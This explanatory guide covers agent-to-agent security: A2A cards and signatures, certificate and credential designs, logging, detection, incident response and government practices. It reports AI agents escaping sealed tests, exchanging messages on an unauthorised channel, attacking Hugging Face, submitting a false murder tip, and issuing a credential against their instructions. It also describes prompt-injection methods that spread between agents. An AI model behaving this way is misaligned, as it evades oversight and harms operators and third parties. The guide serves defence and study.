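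The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to give a task to another, including one that a different company built. Unlike MCP, it doesn't expose the other agent's internal workings. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the caller sees the task's progress and results, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

An agent introduces itself with an agent card, a file at a fixed path on its organisation's website. A simplified card for a supplier's agent might look like this:

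```
{
  "name": "Order desk",
  "description": "Answers questions about orders and invoices.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Supplier 0382" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a"
  }],
  "skills": [{ "id": "invoice-status", "name": "Invoice status" }],
  "signatures": [ ... ]
}
```

The procurement agent's first contact with the order desk would go roughly as follows:

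1. Its client program fetches the card and checks the signature, if there is one.
2. The client picks the first listed interface that it supports and authenticates in the way the card specifies.
3. The client sends a message, such as a question about an invoice. The order desk may answer at once or open a task with its own identifier.
4. The client follows the task until the order desk completes, rejects or cancels it, or it fails.
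5. If the order desk needs a credential or a person's approval on the way, it pauses the task and explains why.

The pause in step 5 doesn't authorise anything by itself. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare advises sending the credential over a separate channel, because every agent that relays a credential can read it. An approval given during one pause doesn't cover later messages on the same task.

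Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the protocol joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), reports more than 150 supporting organisations and live use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. For example, Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. These figures come from the protocol's promoters, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

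### What a signed card proves

A card tells the client where to send work, so a forged one can do a lot of harm. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, warns that someone who substitutes a card can redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes copies that change only the address, and cards whose descriptions contain hidden instructions that the client's model may read.

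To sign a card, the provider converts it to a standard form and signs the result, which lets the client detect any later change. But signing is optional, and in AG2 so is checking the signature, so signing a card doesn't help if the client skips the check.

The signature may include an address where the client can fetch the public key. An attacker can sign a false card with their own key and give that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The client therefore needs independent evidence that the key belongs to supplier 0382, such as a copy received when the two companies signed their contract.

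The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* promotes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says that a signature protects the card's integrity, but that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's description is better because nothing in the card shows how the agent will behave.

A2A also has no standard register of agents, so a company that doesn't know the supplier's web address has to look it up in a catalogue and decide whether to trust the catalogue's operator. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) propose an Agent Name Service for finding agents, as part of a larger security design in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*. They claim provable guarantees against malicious instructions that lie dormant in an agent's memory, but the proofs are about a mathematical model, so they hold for a real system only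 as far as it matches the model.

### Certificates that cover the model and prompt

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) try to establish more about the other agent. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, and partners exchange the authorities' public keys in advance. No authority has power over the others, and each can certify only its own organisation's agents. An attacker who takes over one supplier's authority can therefore certify fake agents for that supplier but not for any other organisation.

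An agent signs each request, and the receiver checks the signature and the certificate, including whether the certificate has expired or been revoked. ATI adds attestation, which checks what the agent is running. The caller's organisation records the approved model, tools and system prompt in the agent's identity token. With every request, the computer that runs the agent sends a signed report of the agent's current setup, and the receiver compares the report with the token. This can reveal a switched model, which checking the certificate alone can't.

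Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that if the computer that makes the report is compromised, the report can be false. A match also shows only that the agent runs what its own employer approved, and the supplier may have approved a bad prompt.

They tested the design on a simulated group of universities, whose agents handled admissions, financial aid and student records. The table shows the share of trials in which each attack was unsuccessful:

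| Attack | No checks | With ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Somebody switches the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody alters its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody resubmits a transfer that the agent has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One university tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Advising notes contain a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
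| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43% to 84%. That average depends on the choice of attacks, and ATI has a specific check for most of the 14, so the individual results are more informative. ATI works very well against false credentials and altered agents but has no measurable effect on hidden instructions. The last attack looks the same as a legitimate request that needs both offices, so ATI records it for review instead of blocking it.

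The rule against processing a transfer twice missed a quarter of the attempts because it looks for the transaction number in what the agent writes to the database, and some models left the number out. Taking the number from the original request would be safer.

The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. But all the organisations ran inside one program on one computer, and the attestation test covered only the receiving organisation's own agents. Nguyen and Husain have released software that also checks the caller's setup, but they didn't use it to produce these results.

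### The same attack on different models

Nguyen and Husain ran identical attacks on five models. The hidden instruction in the advising notes failed in about half of the trials overall, but it succeeded every time on two models and failed in 14 of 15 trials on another.

The exact rates deserve some caution. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and some of the scored trials may have contained an empty reply. Five models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also under test. Still, scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, so a company that tests its defences on one model may badly misjudge them.

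It also makes a partner's choice of model a security matter. A2A doesn't reveal which model an agent uses, so a supplier could replace a model that resists an attack with one that doesn't without its customers knowing. Attestation would at least let them notice the change and test again.

### Credentials from a third party

ATI requires partners to exchange keys before they deal with each other. If every pair is to do so, eight organisations need 28 exchanges and 100 need 4,950. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that avoids these advance exchanges.

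Each agent creates its own decentralised identifier and publishes the matching public key on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single participant controls. The agent can replace its key there without asking a certificate authority. Other parties issue it verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about the agent. For example, a trade body might state that the agent may take orders for supplier 0382. When two agents meet, each proves that it holds its private key and presents the credentials it chooses. The other looks up the keys on the ledger, checks the signatures and decides whether to accept the issuer.

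The prototype used A2A for conversations between organisations, and language models carried out the security steps by following written instructions. Agents running on GPT-4.1 nearly always finished two of the three procedures but often failed the third. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and some misspelled a field while copying a credential, which invalidated the signature.

In one run out of several hundred, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough. One then issued the other a credential, against their instructions, even though nobody was attacking the system. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary code. They would still let a model interpret claims written in free text, which would give a dishonest issuer or agent another place to put instructions.

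The two designs compare as follows:

| | Agent Trust Infrastructure | Decentralised identifiers and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent | Its own organisation | Any issuer that the receiver accepts |
| Where the receiver finds the keys | From partners, in advance | On a shared ledger |
| What the evidence covers | Organisation, role, model, tools and prompt | Any claim an issuer will sign |
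| Main unsolved problem | A compromised computer can send a false report | Nobody has settled who chooses the trusted issuers |

The last problem is serious for the second design. Two strangers can verify each other's signatures through the ledger, but this helps little unless there is an issuer they both trust. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting the European Union's system for listing trusted issuers, which covers people and companies. Until something like that exists for agents, a company with a few dozen regular suppliers would probably do better with certificates.

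The two approaches can overlap. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer gives an agent credentials after testing whether it runs the model it claims and can use the tools it declares. The agent could change afterwards, so the receiver would still want a fresh report. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, finds that none of these credentials can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated.

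### How errors and instructions spread

The six agencies describe a system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents hand work to one another. A small coordination flaw makes the agents repeatedly replan and pass on vague subtasks, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system. Some agents fail partway and invent results, which the next agents treat as true. Then one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which returns harmful instructions. These instructions compromise another agent, spread false information and reach confidential documents.

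Every message in this scenario could have a valid signature, and the first failures can happen without an attacker. Signatures may also make matters worse if agents trust a message's content because its sender is verified.

Experiments suggest that a group of agents can be easier to attack than its members. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) placed hostile content on web pages that agents would read. With GPT-4o, the systems ran the attackers' code in 58–90% of cases, depending on the coordinator. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection. An agent may report a page's instructions to the coordinator without following them, and the coordinator then treats the report as another agent's finding and assigns the harmful step to a different agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates may not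 apply to current systems, but this method of attack doesn't depend on a particular model.

A claim is easier to verify if its original source stays attached as it passes between agents. The six agencies recommend that agents show where the key parts of their answers came from. If the coordinator passed on "the web page says to run this program" instead of "run this program", ordinary code could block the instruction because it came from a web page. Similarly, the warehouse report could include the delivery record's number for the payment system to look up.

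### Ten agents and one false message

Suppose ten agents receive the same false message, and each has an independent 5% chance of accepting it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one agent accepts it in about 40% of cases. One acceptance may be enough for the false claim to spread, because that agent can repeat it to the others under its own genuine signature.

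Independence is doubtful if the agents share a model, since wording that misleads one copy will often mislead the rest. In the extreme case, all ten accept the message together or reject it together:

| | At least one of ten accepts | Six or more accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 40% | About 1 in 360,000 |
| Agents that always agree | 5% | 5% |

Agents that always agree are less likely to have any failures than independent agents, but when one fails they all do. This matters most when a company uses agents to check one another. The six agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A majority vote among ten independent agents would almost never approve the false message, but a vote among ten agents that always agree would be no safer than asking one.

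Real groups fall in between, because agents with the same model may have different instructions and data. The 5% isn't fixed either, because an attacker who can use the same model can try different wordings in private until one works.

Using different models should make the votes more independent, given how differently the five models in the ATI test responded to the same attack. It won't help much if the agents read one another's conclusions before they vote, so each should check the original record and vote before seeing the others' answers.

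### Messages on a channel nobody approved

These measures apply to messages that an organisation expects its agents to send. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used an unauthorised channel. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board.

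That is an average of nearly 60 messages and files per agent. Even if an organisation had required a certificate and a signature for every approved message between agents, and had kept a perfect log, it would have found nothing wrong in the log because the agents were communicating somewhere else. Authenticating who is using one channel can't reveal that another exists.

Two agents can communicate through any place where one can write and the other can read, such as a shared folder, a support ticket or an outside website. An organisation that wants to keep agents apart therefore has to look at everything they can reach. The safest default is to block all such places and open only those that a task needs. Some will have to stay open, because agents that work on the same records can always leave notes in them.

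## How is a misbehaving agent noticed and stopped?

Some bad requests will pass every check, and an agent may misuse a shared folder or support ticket that the company had to leave accessible. The company then has to notice the problem, stop the agent and work out what it did. That last step is only possible if the company was already keeping the right records.

### What to record

SC Media, a security trade publication, lists six kinds of evidence for investigating an agent: the prompt and other context, the available tools, the actions, the delegated authority, the outputs and their later effects, and the configuration. Refused requests are worth adding, because several refusals in a row may be the first sign of trouble. No single component handles all of this, so several have to keep records:

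| Record | Who should keep it |
|---|---|
| The instruction and everything else the model read | The program around the model |
| Model version, standing instructions and tool definitions | The platform that starts the agent |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | The proxy between the agent and its tools |
| Who granted which authority to which agent | The authorisation server |
| Refused requests and the reasons | The policy enforcement point |
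| Payments, emails and changed files | The system that received the request |

All records of a task should include the same task number. Without it, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is hard if several agents made requests in the same second. SC Media suggests testing the delegation records by picking any credential in use and seeing whether the company can trace it to a person within two minutes.

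The configuration record is especially important because investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If the procurement agent paid the wrong account on Monday, it might pay the right one when investigators repeat the task on Tuesday. The model's supplier may also hold some of the evidence, so the participants wanted contracts to guarantee access to it.

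MeriTalk reports that the participants also saw a tension between keeping full records and protecting the confidential material in them. One compromise is to keep the full text in a restricted store and put only its hash in the general log. Most staff could then follow the order of events without reading the confidential text.

### Why the receiving system's log is better evidence

If an investigator asks the procurement agent why it paid account 2096, the agent may say that it checked the supplier register first. But the model generates this answer the same way as its other text, so the answer may be wrong, and a hidden instruction in the invoice may still be influencing the model. The payment system's log contains the time of the request, the account number in it and the credential sent with it. The agent can't edit that log unless somebody has given it access.

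The Philadelphia police had evidence of this kind after an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public police website on 18 July 2026. According to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, officers later found the original submission in the website's own records, so they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

A receiving system's log covers only requests that reached that system, identifies the caller only as well as the credential does, and doesn't show what the agent had read beforehand. Investigators should therefore compare it with the proxy's log. If the payment system recorded a payment and the proxy has no matching request, the agent or somebody else can reach the payment system without going through the proxy.

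Records of a model's reasoning are less dependable. SC Media says that most deployed systems don't expose the model's internal reasoning, and that nobody has verified how faithfully the available summaries reflect it. It recommends recording what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what result it got. That is usually enough to find the input that caused the misbehavior, even if it's not known why the agent followed it.

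### Making changes to a log visible

An intruder who can edit a log may remove the entries that matter. The logging system can make such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one (these hashes are invented and shortened):

```
41  refused: payment to 2096   previous: 77b2   hash: 5e07
42  allowed: payment to 7731   previous: 5e07   hash: a913
43  allowed: email to 0382     previous: a913   hash: 0c6f
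```

If an intruder changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 41, the entry's hash will no longer match the 5e07 stored in entry 42. The intruder could update entry 42 to match, but that would change entry 42's hash, so they would have to update every later entry too.

An intruder who controls the whole log can easily rewrite entries and recompute the hashes that follow. The logging system should therefore send its latest hash every minute or so to a separate system run by different administrators. If an intruder then rewrites older entries, the new chain won't match the stored hashes. Entries added since the last stored hash can still be changed without detection.

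The hash chain doesn't stop anyone from destroying the log, so the company also needs a copy elsewhere. It protects only what the logging system recorded, so it can't be used to detect entries that were false when written or events that were never logged.

### Rules, baselines and decoys

The simplest alerts use fixed rules. SC Media gives a sample rule that raises an alert if any of these is true:

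- the agent's credential comes from an unexpected environment;
- the agent calls a tool that isn't part of its task;
- its volume of output is more than three standard deviations above its past average;
- it makes more calls to other systems than its delegation allows.

An enforcement point can refuse a call to a tool outside the task, or a call over the permitted number, so the company shouldn't rely on an alert to stop either. The alert is still useful because it shows that the agent tried to make the call.

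The condition about output volume uses a behavioural baseline, a record of what is normal for that agent. Baselines can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for. If the procurement agent usually opens 20 contracts a day and has opened 900 today, somebody should investigate, even though it had permission to open each one. But an annual contract review might cause the same increase, and a new model may suddenly change the agent's behaviour. A baseline also wouldn't catch one fraudulent payment of an ordinary size.

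SC Media's approach requires a register of each agent's expected tools and tasks, which it acknowledges most organisations don't have. In the meantime, it suggests keeping a manual list of the agents that do high-consequence work. It also recommends sending agent events to the company's existing security monitoring, because a separate system tends to become "a second console nobody watches".

Someone has to monitor what agents do. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a letter asking whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

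Decoys, also called canaries, avoid much of the difficulty of defining normal behaviour. The company might put a false administrator's key in a folder that no task requires. The key opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alert. An employee or agent might come across the key during an ordinary search, so an alert on its use is more reliable than one on opening the file that contains it. Decoys work well against an agent that looks for extra access, but they don't help if the agent does harm with the access it already has, as with a fraudulent payment to a registered supplier.

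### One harmful call in 100,000

Like the scanners for public skills, a detector for harmful calls will raise mostly false alarms, because harmful calls are so rare. Suppose that a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day and one of them is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

```
True alerts:   1 x 0.90        = 0.9 a day
False alerts:  99,999 x 0.001  = 100 a day
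```

That is about 100 false alerts a day and roughly 110 for each true one. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the false alerts take more than eight hours a day, and the reviewer will have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

SC Media's condition about output volume would do no better. If output volumes follow a normal distribution, about 0.135% of ordinary calls will be more than three standard deviations above the average by chance. Applying this condition alone to every call would produce about 135 false alerts a day.

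A company has several ways to improve the ratio:

| Change | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.9 | 111 |
| Catch 99% of harmful calls | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |
| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Check only the 2,000 calls that send, pay or change something | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Put every alert through a second check | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

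Catching more harmful calls barely improves the ratio, because nearly all alerts come from harmless calls. Checking fewer calls works well if the harmful call is among the 2,000 checked, but the detector would then miss an agent that only reads things it shouldn't. The last row assumes that the second check catches 90% of the harmful calls it receives, wrongly confirms 1% of the false alerts, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Even then, the two checks together miss nearly one harmful call in five.

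In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude, Anthropic's model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

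The second stage involved too many transcripts for people to review. At one minute per transcript, one reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years. The search found the known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many others it might have missed.

### Stopping the agent and finding the damage

Suppose that the procurement agent tries to use the decoy key at 10:00. The company's response might go like this:

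1. **Stop the agent.** The proxy refuses all its further calls, and the platform freezes its container. Freezing is better than deleting, because the memory may contain the text that misled the agent.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The company withdraws the agent's certificate, access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys, as well as any authority it has passed to other agents.
3. **Isolate what it could reach.** Administrators close its open connections and stop other agents from reading its notes.
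4. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the container, the notes and the logs before anyone cleans up, and ask outside suppliers to keep their records.
5. **Find the reach of the damage.** Investigators list every payment, email and changed file, using the receiving systems' logs. They then check what other agents and automated processes did with the results.
6. **Restore.** The company rebuilds the agent from versions it has verified, reverses the changes it can, and tests the controls before the agent starts again.

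The early steps overlap in practice. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded when its own cloud keys appeared in a public code repository in May. No AI agent was involved. The agency removed the repository from view, preserved a copy, took its development environment offline and reset the credentials. It had to reset them because someone might already have copied the repository.

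SC Media notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls within seconds, so the first step often has to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier that blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. But if the company in the example stopped its agents on all 100 false alerts, it would interrupt their work about every 14 minutes. It would do better to stop an agent automatically when the evidence is strong, such as the use of a decoy key, and to hold only the suspicious payment when the evidence is weaker.

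Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down its entire system unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud service, advises companies to list each system's credentials in advance and decide which parts they can isolate without stopping production. For the procurement agent, this might mean staff can still pay suppliers by hand while the agent is offline.

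Isolating one machine may not stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent works through many services. Participants in NIST's workshop therefore discussed containing an agent based on what it is authorised to reach. If the agent has access to the mail system, the contract archive and the payment system, all three should start refusing its requests.

Some effects are permanent. The company can correct a changed record, but it can't make a supplier forget a rival's price, and the bank may be unable to recover a payment.

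### Why a revoked token may still work

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the payment system can check the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This check is fast, but it doesn't detect whether somebody has revoked the token.

Suppose the company revokes a token that has 15 minutes left, and a thief has a copy that works on another machine. At two calls a second, the thief can make up to 15 × 60 × 2 = 1,800 more calls. Freezing the agent doesn't prevent this, since the thief isn't using the agent. The number depends on how the payment system checks tokens:

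| Check | Further calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Up to 1,800 |
| Status with the authorisation server, reusing each answer for a minute | Up to 120 |
| Status with the authorisation server on every call | None, apart from calls already under way |

Checking the token's status every time adds a delay. If the authorisation server is unavailable, the payment system should refuse the call, while a service that only shows delivery dates might reasonably rely on a recent answer. If all requests pass through one proxy, the company can also block the token there, and the block takes effect as soon as the proxy has the new rule.

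Revoking one token may leave others in use. If the procurement agent has delegated a task to an invoice-checking agent, the second agent has its own token, which stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. The company can find that token only if it recorded the delegation. Services usually check a certificate when a connection opens, so an agent with a revoked certificate may be able to keep using a connection that is already open.

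### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review groups them as follows:

| Stage | Practices | What the agencies recommend, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, drills and outside auditors |
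| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Decoys, and logs that agents can't access |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keeping refused tool calls, and pausing similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Rebuilding from verified versions |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with victims' response teams |

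The agencies advise operators to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies they recommend also cover monitor outages and tampering. An operator should therefore have a rule for whether an agent may continue when it can't be monitored.

Deleting a container after each task prevents an intruder from remaining in it, but may also destroy evidence. The platform should therefore copy what investigators will need before it deletes the container.

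The agencies suggest replaying the incident before a restart to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Since a model may behave differently the second time, the more useful test is to resend the recorded requests to the controls and check that they are blocked.

CISA says the practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. National Law Review says the practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents, and expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That is plausible, but not every practice will transfer. A purchasing department can keep records of refused tool calls, but it can't preserve the weights of a model that another company runs. National Law Review also calls the document the first government effort of its kind for agents, which overlooks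 the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May.

### What counts as a control incident

The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on its task or the operator's means of human oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

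"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act, so the term excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the procurement agent to pay an attacker, that isn't a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent. It may be a control incident if the agent pays the wrong account to finish its task sooner and nobody told it to.

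This distinction helps the company learn from an incident, since the first case calls for better protection against outside text and the second raises questions about how the model behaves. It is less useful when the alert arrives at 10:00, because the company may need days to find out whether an outsider was involved and has to stop the payments either way. It should use the same emergency procedure for both cases and classify the incident later.

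The false tip in Philadelphia shows how much can depend on an implicit limit. Anthropic said the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The case arguably fits the definition if the action was significant enough, because nobody told the model to invent a witness and most operators would assume it shouldn't.

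### What NIST plans to revise

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of NIST's general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. It replaced the 2012 version. The ten practices build on this guide, though it wasn't written for agents.

NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out further work. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other harmful actions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had presented much the same division to the workshop.

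The division could help with cases like the one in Philadelphia, where the model used a public form in the ordinary way. Police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), so a response plan that starts only after a security breach might never have started.

NIST also plans to examine whether its guidance on log management, SP 800-92, should cover evidence from AI systems. It has set no deadlines for any of this work.

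### Time to detect and time to notify

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the ten practices leave out affected third parties and identity logs, which record logins and the use of credentials. Parnes is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response, and so has a commercial interest in the point about logs.

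The agencies recommend notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that weren't its final target, so the criticism about third parties is too strong if it means that the agencies forgot them. But notification protects a victim only after the operator has noticed the incident. The practices are mainly for the organisation running the agent, and offer less to an outside organisation trying to detect that agent independently.

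Parnes's argument about identity logs is stronger. National Law Review lists the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as the layers to monitor, with no separate layer for identity. The agencies do recommend revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, and an investigator would need identity logs to find out where the agent used them.

Victims can wait a long time to be notified. Parnes reports that 84 days passed between access to an Australian Medicare portal and notification. That includes the time taken both to detect the access and to notify people, so we can't tell which was slow. Parnes also cites Google's May breach, but both accounts are second-hand.

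The statements from Anthropic and the Philadelphia police make it possible to separate the two delays:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the false tip | 18 July | |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic notifies the police | 7 October | 9 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but nearly all of the delay was in detection. They had the submission in their own records throughout. The website's email system had flagged it as spam, which kept it from investigators but also meant nobody had a reason to examine it.

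Anthropic was also slow to detect some of its models' break-ins. It began reviewing its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It didn't find another incident, which happened in January, until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. If a similar deadline had applied to the false tip, the police would have heard about it after 75 days instead of 81.

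## How much of this do organisations do today?

Several bodies have published lists of the controls organisations should apply to their agents. It is harder to find out how many organisations use them, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell such controls.

### What the frameworks ask for

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorts the risks into five categories, then lists practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Some practices are easy to check. For example, organisations should compare their register of agents with the agents actually running, and an auditor can repeat that comparison. Others only state an aim, such as having agents consider how far to trust each data source. The guidance sets no levels or pass marks, so two organisations could both claim to follow it while sharing few practices.

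Anthropic's guide, also from May, grades controls in three tiers. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Pomerium, even the lowest tier requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and refusal by default. The middle tier adds certificates, mutual TLS and a sandbox for each agent. The top tier adds attestation and a fresh authorisation decision for every action.

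The web page for Anthropic's guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), lists its three tiers as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. A company that describes itself as "Advanced" could therefore mean the middle tier or the top one. Anthropic also expects each tier's requirements to move down a tier as the field develops, so any claim to have reached a tier needs a date.

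OWASP (2025) published its list of the top ten risks for agents in December 2025. The list raises awareness of risks but gives organisations little to comply with. The controls are in a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP intends each one to be testable. Each requirement has a level from 1 (all AI systems) to 3 (critical infrastructure and similar systems), and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

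The table shows the most checkable demand in each area. A "test" is a check that can fail, a "setting" is a control somebody can look for, and a "document" is a record. The entries for Anthropic's guide come from Pomerium and *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*.

| Area | Six agencies | Anthropic's guide | AISVS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Test: compare the register with running agents | Setting: cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Test (chapters 5 and 9) |
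| Models, packages and skills | Document: register of components, SBOMs | Document: AI bill of materials | Test (chapter 6, on models) |
| Tools | Test: verify approved versions regularly | Setting: list of approved tools, checks on inputs | Test (chapter 10, on MCP) |
| Rules on actions | Test: see whether agents can bypass safeguards | Setting: refusal by default | Test (chapter 9) |
| Other agents | Test: attack several agents together | Setting: tracing across agents | Test (chapter 9) |
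| Detection and response | Test: rehearse the response plan | Test: measure how quickly people notice problems | Test (chapter 12) |

A testable requirement can still be easy to meet. OWASP gives this example from AISVS 1.0: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company that replaces an API key once a year meets this requirement, though it may fail other AISVS requirements. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide treats API keys with a rotation policy as a known gap even at the lowest tier.

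Anthropic's guide also suggests asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Rotating a key makes an attacker's work more tedious, but if the agent never holds the key, an attacker can't steal it from the agent. Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* doubts that tedium is so weak a deterrent, because attackers also have to pay for the models they use. The objection is fair, but the guide puts the marginal cost of turning a vulnerability into a working attack in dollars, which many attackers can afford to pay repeatedly.

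### Surveys and informed guesses

More than two-thirds of organisations suspect that AI agents have already accessed data beyond their intended scope, according to a 2026 report on agent identity security cited in the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*. The post doesn't give the survey's funder, sample size or question wording. It cites the figure in support of sending every agent's actions through a gateway.

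Even a well-run survey with this result would measure only suspected overreach. A company that can't tell its agents' requests from its employees' has reason to suspect overreach but can't confirm it. The figure may therefore reflect poor logs more than misbehaving agents, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach.

People who work in the field are mostly pessimistic. Valenzuela (2026), in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a checklist for SANS, claims that most organisations can't count the non-human identities in their systems, govern them or detect when somebody has compromised one. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that most organisations haven't finished zero trust even for people, and that old systems, flat networks and internal politics keep most between the first two of the four stages in CISA's maturity model. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog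 post about a draft of AISVS, says that most teams are further from implementing the chapter on agents than any other. These are judgements rather than measurements, though the explanation in Resilient Cyber draws on years of work with US federal agencies.

Direct observation of products and documents is better evidence, even if it covers less. One example is the survey in which most MCP installation guides told readers to run unverified code. Another is a vendor's admission about its own product. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, acknowledges that the company's formal audit logs don't capture activity in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Customers can send a record of every tool call to their own monitoring system instead, but they have to set that up. Clinton has no obvious reason to invent this gap in the logs.

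### Agentverse, a platform examined from outside

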